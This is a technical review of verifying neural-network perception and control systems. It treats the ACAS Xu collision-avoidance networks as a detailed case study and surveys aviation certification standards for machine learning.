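A closed-loop proof about the braking car has to cover every step of the loop. The true distance affects the picture, the network estimates the distance from the picture, the controller turns the estimate into a braking command, and the brakes change the true distance. The plant model describes the brakes, and a verification tool can in principle bound the network's output. But the step from distance to picture depends on the weather, the light, the lens and what the pedestrian is wearing, and no one has equations for it. Researchers have tried several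 substitutes for such equations.

### Small changes to one picture

Local robustness avoids the question of what a picture shows. It takes one picture x₀ and requires every picture close to it to produce nearly the same output:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the network, ε limits the change in the pixels and δ limits the change in the output. Engineers can write this property without defining what a pedestrian looks like, which probably explains much of its popularity. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observed that researchers relied largely on such properties because they had not addressed how to characterise a set of images.

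The formula compares the network only with itself, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a tree can still be perfectly robust. Engineers often start from pictures that people have labelled, but each label gives the right answer for only one picture. To cover more, they usually define a small region around each picture in the training set, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A new frame from the same camera will almost certainly fall outside these regions.

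Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) note in *Automotive Perception Software Development* that engineers who ask for robustness often don't say what counts as a small change. If a pedestrian in a dark coat with pixel values around 40 moves sideways by one pixel in front of a wall with values around 200, the values along the edge of the coat change by about 160. The competition's proofs about vision transformers allowed a change of 1.

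*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a method that moves objects within the scene instead of altering pixels independently. It bounds how much these movements can change each pixel, then carries those bounds through the controller and the plant. The closed-loop result covers physically meaningful changes, but the method requires a mapping from the state of the world to the image.

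### A network in place of the camera

For complicated real scenes, an exact mapping of this kind often does not exist. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a neural network to approximate one. Their task was to keep a small aircraft on a runway as it taxied at 5 m/s, using pictures from a wing-mounted camera. The aircraft's state consists of its distance p from the centreline and the angle θ between its heading and the runway. The control network estimates both from the picture, and a formula sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

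The stand-in for the camera is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training pictures. This generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between pictures from the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues connected the generator to the control network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing tools can verify it.

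They divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells, calculated the possible steering angles in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway at a reasonably small angle stays on the runway. If the angle is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day for future work. The images were also much simpler than a camera's. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how the team reduced them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey.

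The team tried two ways of making the generator simple enough to verify. One of the resulting generators appeared to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof that used it could have been valid but applied to almost no pictures with a dash in them. To catch such omissions, the team measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator could produce. This exposed the bad generator, but it can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training pictures.

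In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) made the latent variables physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. They tested this on a car that has to stop before an obstacle, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They proved 4,677 cells safe, found unsafe runs from 3,498, and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all because they had not yet analysed them. This took 550 hours of computation on graphics processors. On an easier grey version with an older GAN, they settled every cell, including the 38% that the best earlier method had left unresolved.

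Computation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, at least for images of 32 by 32 pixels. However, Akinwande and colleagues proved their result for a car whose camera is replaced by a network that imitates images from a driving simulator. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates this network to the camera.

### Assumed limits on the error

Another approach leaves the picture out of the proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's estimate as the true value plus an error:

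y = g(x) + v

Here x is the system's state, g(x) is the quantity the network should report, such as a distance, and v is the error. If v has a known limit, the proof needs no model of the camera. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks the controller against the worst sequence of errors from a given set over a whole run.

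Under the earlier rule, a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking with at least 35 m left. If the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m, the car can start braking when the estimate falls to 37 m. The true distance is then at least 35 m, so the proof still holds.

If low sun makes the network overestimate the distance by 5 m, the obstacle is only 32 m away when the estimate is 37 m. The car travels 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 22 m, but it needs 25 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h), although its brakes work as the proof assumes. If the network misses the obstacle altogether, there is no distance estimate, so a limit in metres cannot describe the error.

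The engineer could allow for an error of 5 m, but that figure also needs a justification. Akinwande and colleagues report that one of their perception networks had an average distance error of 0.38 m on new simulated images, but an average does not limit the largest error. Geng and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on a hand-chosen limit, because this rules out a formal guarantee.

A perception contract specifies how accurate the network must be for the system-level proof to work, based on how much error the controller can tolerate. Engineers then test the network against the contract. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a landing aircraft and a drone that flies through gates. Their method identifies conditions in which the system is safe and conditions that might make it unsafe, such as a low sun. The contract gives testers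 an exact target, but the evidence that the network meets it still comes from tests, and it is hard to show by testing that failures are rare.

### Limits estimated from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates an error limit from recorded runs. An engineer takes the largest error in each of N runs, sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and picks the one in position

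⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. The chance that the next run contains a larger error is then at most 5%. The errors can follow any distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. In practice, the next run has to take place in the same kind of conditions as the recorded ones.

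Geng and colleagues tighten the limits on perception error by letting them depend on the system's state, because errors may be larger in some states, such as when high speed blurs a camera's images. They divide the states into regions, calculate a limit for each, and split the allowed failure probability α among the regions. They then calculate the set of states the closed-loop system can reach, assuming the worst error within these limits. With probability at least 1 − α, the system stays within this set throughout a run. The sets were much smaller than those from a method whose limits vary with time, both for a simulated car climbing a hill and for a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors.

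This guarantee is poorly suited to very rare failures. The formula gives no finite limit unless N + 1 is at least 1/α, so an α of one in a billion per run would require about a billion recorded runs. Each recording must also include the true state, which the camera can't supply. The recordings must come from runs with the controller that the system will use, so engineers need new ones whenever they retrain it.

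Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measured the effect of changing conditions. In one simulation, an agent has to come within 2 units of a target in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using a noisy estimate of the target's position. They recorded 200 estimates at each of 576 positions, converted them into ranges of probabilities, and calculated that the agent would succeed at least 58% of the time. They then added a constant bias to the estimates.

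| Bias in the estimated position | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.45 units | 50.5% |
| 2.60 units | 26.3% |
| 2.80 units | 9.2% |
| 3.00 units | 2.5% |

The 58% guarantee is already false at a bias of 2.45 units. The controller has not changed, but a bias of more than 2 units puts the apparent target outside the circle that counts as success.

Peper and colleagues also propose a check that uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely the old model is to fit it. The typical estimate was 65% to 78% without a bias and zero for every bias in the table. They excluded smaller biases because they could not tell whether these broke the guarantee, so the experiment does not show how well the check handles marginal cases. Engineers also have to sample the new conditions before deployment, so the check can't help with conditions they didn't think to sample.

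### What carmakers write down instead

In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who work on perception for automated driving in Sweden, at three carmakers, a supplier and a data-labeling company. The researchers held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, with participants who included product owners, system architects, machine learning engineers and a safety engineer. They sorted the transcripts by theme, and few new themes emerged after the fifth interview. They then discussed the findings at a workshop with 25 practitioners, five of whom had also been interviewed.

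The participants could state requirements for a whole car. One gave the example of colliding with an object no more than once in a billion hours. Breaking such a requirement down into requirements for the learned parts was difficult. About 90% of participants discussed this breakdown, and several reported that traditional methods were hard to apply. One said that "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements."

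Even an accuracy target was hard to choose. One participant asked whether a network that finds everything would be good enough if half of its detections were wrong. Another asked how to tell whether the data included a wide enough variety of child pedestrians. Annotators also get confused, for example about which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. Their labels are the closest thing the network has to a definition, so it learns their inconsistencies too.

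The companies use two substitutes for a complete specification: operational design domains (ODDs), which describe the road and weather conditions a system is meant for, and scenarios, which are particular situations within those conditions. Participants described starting with rough requirements, testing scenarios in simulation and on real roads, and revising the requirements based on the results. ODDs came up in all seven interviews and scenarios in six.

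ODDs and scenarios are useful for choosing tests and training data because they describe the world in terms people understand. But they don't specify which pixel arrays show a snowy night. The car also has to detect with its own sensors when it has left its ODD, which participants considered a challenge in itself.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The percentages count people who discussed a topic, not necessarily people who agreed about it. The questions covered requirements, data and safety cases rather than formal proof. The study is good evidence that these companies lacked the specification a proof would need, but it does not show that the lack of one is why they didn't use proofs.

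### Would a better language help?

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* attributes part of the problem to the languages engineers use to write specifications. In VNN-LIB, the format used in the 2025 verification competition, the one-line robustness property takes a couple of thousand lines for a single small picture. The format has no formally defined meaning and cannot refer to a dataset. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers write the property concisely and apply it to every picture in a dataset. Vehicle can also pass the result to a proof assistant for use in proofs about a larger system.

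The paper divides such a proof into three steps:

1. The network satisfies a condition on its input and output numbers.
2. Any network that satisfies this condition behaves correctly in terms of the real problem.
3. If the network behaves correctly, the whole system is safe.

Step 2 requires a description of how things in the world become numbers. The paper calls the mismatch between the things and the numbers the embedding gap. The description may be only a change of units for a network that reads a drug concentration, but for one that reads camera images it has to cover everything that turns a street into pixels.

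A better specification language helps engineers who know what they want to write, as Airbus's engineers did for braking distance, but nobody knows what to write for pedestrians. The paper acknowledges that the inputs a network will meet usually have no precise mathematical definition, and that even its ideal language "does not address the fundamental problem" of carrying a proof from the world to the network's numbers, because the same work would then have to be done in the conversion between them.

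*CAMUS* suggests using a simulator for that conversion, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws as one. It is then an exact question whether a network avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. Proving the answer requires at least a partial formal description of the simulator's drawing functions, which the proposal leaves for later work.

Engineers could use a language like Vehicle to record their assumptions, such as that the camera's distance error never exceeds 2 m, and a proof assistant could check what follows from them. The engineers would still have to find out whether the error stays within 2 m when the sun is low.

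## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as a case study

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) tells an unmanned aircraft when and which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. This task is much easier to specify than recognising a pedestrian, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and a collision can be defined geometrically. Researchers have also built a version of ACAS Xu from neural networks small enough for current tools to verify, which makes it a favourable case for formal assurance.

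### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting in the early 2010s as a successor to TCAS, the rule-based system on today's airliners. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by developers of ACAS X, explains that TCAS had become hard to improve because changing one of its many rules could affect collisions and false alarms in ways that were hard to predict.

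ACAS X chooses its advice by comparing costs instead of following rules. Its developers model an encounter as an MDP in which the other aircraft (the intruder) accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. They assign a large cost to a near-collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and small costs to issuing or reversing advice. A program then uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision, to find the expected future cost of each piece of advice in each state. The same method computes a shield, but with risks in place of costs. The program stores the expected costs in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current state and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

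For horizontal turns, the state has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system can advise a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers thinned it to 120 million states with five costs each, but it still needed over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the computer on a small aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a single network of about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. To increase speed, researchers later replaced this network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine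 values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 units. The networks learned by imitating the table and not by RL, although the table solves the kind of problem that RL addresses.

The two best options in a state often have nearly equal costs, so a small error can change the advice. A network trained in the ordinary way reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turns. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they made the best option look worse or another option look better. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near-collisions than the table (1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55) and gave fewer alerts. Julian and colleagues suggested that the network did better because its output varies smoothly between the table's grid points, but they also noted "significant certification concerns" about neural networks.

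### Properties of single decisions

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early exact verifier and used the 45 networks as its main test. It specified ten properties, one of which requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The networks then became the field's standard benchmark, and researchers still test new methods on them, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

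The ten properties are less authoritative than their long use suggests. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked them on the operational tables, one for each previous piece of advice. Four of the ten properties fail on at least one table, so some of the networks passed tests that the system they stand in for would fail. Compression may not have caused this mismatch, because the networks came from an early version of the table. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should count as the correct specification, a question on which engineers can disagree even when the system has seven well-defined inputs.

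All ten are also open-loop properties. A network can always advise a turn when an intruder is ahead and still cause a collision, because the turn may be too slow or the advice may change a second later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) obtained closed-loop guarantees for a simpler system with smaller networks, but only with both aircraft's speeds fixed, and the analysis took 227 hours of processor time.

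### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety across the networks' whole operating range. They assumed the easiest reasonable conditions for the networks, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each command exactly and immediately. A real system faces harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

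Their method starts from collisions and works back in time:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell and each possible command, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each. Discard any state in which the network would have given a different command.
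4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is inactive.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every cell, no encounter can end in a near-collision, at least for a version of the system that rounds its inputs the same way. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a starting position that leads to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding, and use a finer grid if the near-collision disappears.

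The method only needs to run the network, not determine which units are on or off, so it works with networks of any size. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs.

The attempt at a proof failed. The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. Sensor noise and slow pilots could not have caused it, because the favourable assumptions ruled them out. In one case the likely cause was how the networks receive the angle to the intruder. As the intruder passes directly behind, this angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved. At that moment the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near-collision followed a few seconds later.

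Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved that the rounded version was safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers speeds at which few unmanned aircraft fly. They also checked for near-collisions only once per second of flight. When they lowered the range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

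Random simulations under the same assumptions tested whether ordinary testing would have caught these failures. They were run in 100 batches of 1.5 million for level flight and 100 for changing altitude.

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a near-collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

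In level flight, a single batch is enough to show that the system is unsafe. With changing altitude, an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch means that about 93% of batches would contain none, so a team that ran 1.5 million simulations, as Julian and colleagues did, would probably see no near-collisions. The failures at higher speeds did not appear even in 150 million simulations.

Bak and Tran searched the networks but not the original table, so their results don't show whether the compression introduced these failures or the table already had them.

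### How an average can hide a bad turn

In one of the near-collisions, the system causes the danger. The aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (125 km/h), and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 km/h) at the same altitude. If neither aircraft had turned, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet to the right, as calculated from the starting positions and speeds. After seven seconds, the network starts advising right turns and continues for almost a minute. The aircraft turns nearly 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

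The usual safety score for collision avoidance would not single out this run. The score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

Suppose that 1,000 encounters in a large simulation would end in a near-collision without any system. System A prevents 900 of these near-collisions but causes 20 in encounters that would have been harmless. System B prevents 880 and causes none. With either system, 120 near-collisions occur, so both have a risk ratio of 0.12, even though only system A causes new ones.

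The score also depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs, because Julian and colleagues weighted their simulated encounters by probability, as is normal. An intruder flying at almost the speed of sound behind a very slow aircraft is rare, so even a consistent failure there would hardly change the average.

This is reasonable if the aim is to minimise the total number of collisions. A regulator might well accept system A if it prevented far more collisions than any alternative. But the regulator would want to know about the 20 it caused, because engineers may be able to remove them, and because pilots and the public may judge a collision the system caused more harshly than one it failed to prevent. The backward search finds such cases without requiring an estimate of how common they are. It doesn't measure how much they matter in practice, so it complements the risk ratio but can't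 replace it.

### What the standard contains

In December 2020, the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386 and ED-275 respectively. The second volume, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), describes the algorithms. According to the text reproduced by GlobalSpec, which sells standards, the document does not discuss how to optimise "the lookup tables". Boniol and colleagues, who worked from the standard, describe the tables as the exact logic used in operation.

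The developers' own accounts also describe the collision-avoidance logic as tables. Katz and colleagues describe the accepted ACAS X logic as a numeric table and mention neural networks only as a way to compress it that recent work has explored. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) reports that ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, also uses tables, and studies networks as a way to save memory.

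Some research papers contain wording that could be mistaken for a report that aircraft already use the networks. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which supplied the rounding idea that Bak and Tran built on, lists the steps researchers follow and includes "In deployed systems, use the neural networks to provide control advisories." In context, this step describes how the networks would be used.

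The standard therefore specifies tables, and neither it nor the developers' papers identify a fielded version that uses the networks. A manufacturer might still have put networks in a product without saying so, because the standard lets manufacturers choose their software and hardware as long as the output is as intended. However, they are expected to compare their product with reference results for about 2,600 test encounters, and a network that sometimes gives different advice from the table would have difficulty matching those results.

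### How the developers validated the table

There was no proof that the table prevents every collision either. Its model allows the intruding aircraft to accelerate at random, so some encounters end in a collision whatever the system advises. The case for accepting it is based mainly on simulation and flight tests.

The simulations draw on encounter models, statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Researchers built the ACAS X models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. A program generates encounters that resemble the recorded ones and runs each with and without the system. Because near-collisions are rare, testers often generate dangerous encounters more frequently than they would occur and correct for this when they average the results.

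The minutes of a joint meeting held to approve the ACAS Xu standard record that each chart of risk ratios summarised 300 million simulated encounters (RTCA, 2020). For ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. That is ten times the 3 billion failure-free hours that the aviation requirement calls for, but the hours were simulated and included near-collisions.

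Besides an overall average, the committee compared results across 13 kinds of horizontal encounter and 10 kinds of vertical encounter, which testers had devised to stress the system. In one test, having two aircraft coordinate their turns reduced near-collisions by 45.6% overall but made two of the 13 horizontal kinds worse, by an average of 15.9%. The testers investigated both and concluded that the problem in one was concentrated at extremely low speeds, below about 100 feet per second, which they considered probably unrealistic. Breaking down the results this way reveals some of what an average hides, but only for the kinds of encounter that testers think to separate. The aircraft that turned back into danger was flying at 114 feet per second, just above the speeds that the committee discounted.

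Developers also used RL to help assure the controller, which they had not trained with RL. In adaptive stress testing, an RL program controls the simulated surroundings and earns rewards for finding likely ways to make the system fail. Collision avoidance was one of the first uses of this technique.

Flight tests covered far fewer encounters. During the development of ACAS Xa, aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters, which helped engineers correct their simulations. Airline pilots and others then flew with the system in normal operations for nine months, which led to changes in its alerts and tracking.

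Researchers have also applied formal methods to the ACAS X family. Katz and colleagues list hybrid systems models, which combine continuous flight with discrete advice, methods based on game theory, and methods based on Petri nets, which model sequences of events. These methods can cover every outcome that their assumptions allow, which simulation cannot. But in the approval process the review describes, the committees discuss safety and alerting figures from simulation, and manufacturers then show that their equipment meets the published standard. Formal analysis supplemented this process but was not required for approval.

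### Networks with a safety net

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a way to use the networks without proving that they prevent collisions. Since the authorities already accept the table, developers only need to show that the new system gives the same advice as the table.

The engineers divide the range of inputs into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, a verifier checks that the network can give only advice that the table gives at one or more of the corners. A fast, approximate verifier handles most boxes, and slower, exact tools handle the rest. If a box fails, the engineers store that part of the original table. In flight, a simple program finds which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the stored part of the table, which the team calls a safety net. Christensen and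 colleagues later built on this idea, but compared the network and table only at the grid points.

Damour and colleagues also trained new networks. The table contains all the data that matter, so they trained the networks to memorise the whole table, encouraging the overfitting that normally makes a network do badly on new data. The stored boxes took up about 4 kilobytes for the new networks, compared with 974 for the original ones.

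These results assume level flight, with the two aircraft at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which leaves 304,000 boxes. The exact tools took 48 to 63 hours to check them. Letting both speeds vary would increase the number of boxes 121-fold, to 36.8 million, and at the same rate the checks would take eight to ten months on the same computer. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds represent the worst case most of the time. Bak and Tran's near-collisions often involved very different speeds, so this assumption would need careful checking before anyone relied on it.

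A larger safety net also takes up more memory, which reduces the benefit of compression. Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 megabytes for each of the five tables, even with one input fixed. They also compared five of the original networks with the operational tables. The advice matched in 92–99% of the states with no conflict in the table, but in only 57–70% of those with a turn advisory. The second range is much lower than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported. Part of the difference probably comes from the change of table, since the operational tables have about 90 million states each, while the one Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in total.

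Boniol and colleagues then removed the need for a network by converting each table into a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions but stores identical branches only once. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes in total, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the tables, and give exactly the same advice at every grid point. They were also faster on average than the networks on a desktop computer. Engineers can check properties directly on the diagrams, which is how the four violations were found. The diagrams store only the best advice and not the costs, so they can't yet handle encounters with several intruders, where ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each one.

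### How far the case generalises

The ACAS Xu networks passed checks on their individual decisions and did well in 1.5 million simulations, yet they could still steer an aircraft into a near-collision. This one prototype is enough to show that such evidence can be insufficient, but not to show how often other learned controllers have similar faults.

ACAS Xu's engineers also had an approved table, which most learned controllers lack, to use as the specification and, in the hybrid design, as the fallback. Nobody has a table of correct actions for driving through a city, and a company that had one small enough to store would have less reason to train a network. The main reason for using networks in ACAS Xu was to save memory, and the decision diagrams now achieve most of that saving without learning, at least for a single intruder.

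The case provides less evidence of how regulators would treat a proof. Researchers proposed ways to certify the networks, but the published record includes no decision by an aviation authority to accept or reject a proposal. An authority might therefore have approved a hybrid system with a complete equivalence proof.

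## What certification rules ask for and leave out

An aviation authority asked to approve the ACAS Xu networks would have had no established rules written for such systems. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that European and US authorities accept, covers ordinary aircraft software. The work it requires depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), graded from A to E by how much harm a failure could do. A failure could destroy the aircraft at DAL A, would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload at DAL C, and would not affect safety at DAL E.

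### From a requirement to a line of code

Suppose that an aircraft has to warn its pilots when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Under DO-178C, developers work roughly as follows:

1. They write the warning down as a requirement and refine it into more detailed ones.
2. They write the code and record which requirement each part of it serves.
3. They review each stage against the one before.
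4. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

Engineers call the measurement in step 4 structural coverage. If the tests for every requirement never run a line of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. At DAL C the tests have to run every statement. At DAL B they also have to make every decision come out both true and false. At DAL A they also have to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself, which for the landing-gear warning takes three cases: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

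Neither the tracing nor the coverage measurement works for a trained network, which is partly why Collins turned to overrides. Engineers cannot trace a weight's exact value, such as 0.37 rather than 0.38, to any requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

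A network whose weights no longer change normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that its outputs are not random, but that its logic comes from correlations in data rather than from requirements that a person wrote. People sometimes attribute the problem to randomness instead. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European standards body's working group on AI, mentions the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems.

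### Proof is already acceptable for ordinary software

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and developers must justify its assumptions. They still need to run some tests on the real hardware. Cofer and Steven Miller published case studies of certification under DO-333 in 2014, so the idea of proof as certification evidence is not new to the industry.

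Developers who replace tests with proofs also lose the coverage measurement, so they have to show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. This would be hard for most formal safe RL. For example, a learned controller proven never to let a car hit an obstacle could still brake hard on an empty motorway. The proof covers one requirement, and the developers would still have to account for everything else the network does.

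A shield or other override is easier to fit into these rules because engineers can write it as ordinary code, trace it to requirements and prove properties of it under DO-333. Collins did something close to this with the monitor and decision component of its collision-avoidance system. Assessors already have rules for judging such a proof, though it would not certify the network being overridden.

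Airbus found that a proof about a trained network may not hold for the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. Developers relying on a proof about the original network would likewise need to show that it still holds after conversion.

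### The draft standard for machine learning

EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with these problems. In 2021 the committee published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. The committee has since been drafting a new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

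The draft adds a stage for machine learning before the usual software and hardware development. Developers specify what the learned component must do, check that the data are correct and representative, train the network, and verify it on separate data. They then implement the network under DO-178C and the equivalent hardware standard. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), authorities are expected to recognise the finished standard as a means of complying with Europe's future rules.

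The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The network must not keep learning in service, and developers cannot use the standard for anything above DAL C. The committee left RL to a second issue.

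The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. By June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December, along with a gap analysis for RL, due on 30 June 2027. The committee's first gap analysis came out more than five years before the due date of the standard it was meant to prepare. At that pace, guidance on RL would arrive in about 2033, although the committee might be quicker because it would be extending an existing standard.

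The draft's DAL C limit seems to allow learned components mainly where testing could provide most of the evidence. Rules for large aircraft allow a failure of DAL C severity at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies of a system could complete in about four months. This is only a rough guide, because the rules don't require a measured failure rate for software. The draft offers no route at DAL A, where testing would take one copy 340,000 years and a proof would add the most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B.

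### Why RL has to wait

Much of the evidence in the draft and EASA's guidance concerns data. A developer of a supervised network has a fixed set of examples and can show that the labels are correct, that the examples cover the intended conditions, and that the network performs well on examples that were not used in training.

An RL controller has no fixed, labeled training set. Its training data come from its own actions, so they change as the policy changes, and a policy that learns to avoid part of the state space stops collecting data there. The data also contain only rewards, not the correct action for each state. Certification evidence would have to cover the simulator and the reward function instead, and there are no agreed criteria for when either is good enough.

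A developer could try to get around this by training a policy with RL and then training a second network to imitate it. The second network would be trained by supervised learning, much as the ACAS Xu networks were trained on a table. But an assessor would probably still ask why the policy's actions count as correct answers. A proof that the policy is safe would give the developer at least part of an answer.

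Two research proposals aim to fill this gap, but neither has official standing. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) bases its approach on how critical and how autonomous an application is. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The committee drew on the original AMLAS for ED-324, so it may find the RL version useful.

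### EASA's proposals

EASA is writing regulations at the same time, because the EU's AI Act requires it to align aviation rules with the Act. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general requirements for EASA to apply later to particular areas of aviation. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend it to RL.

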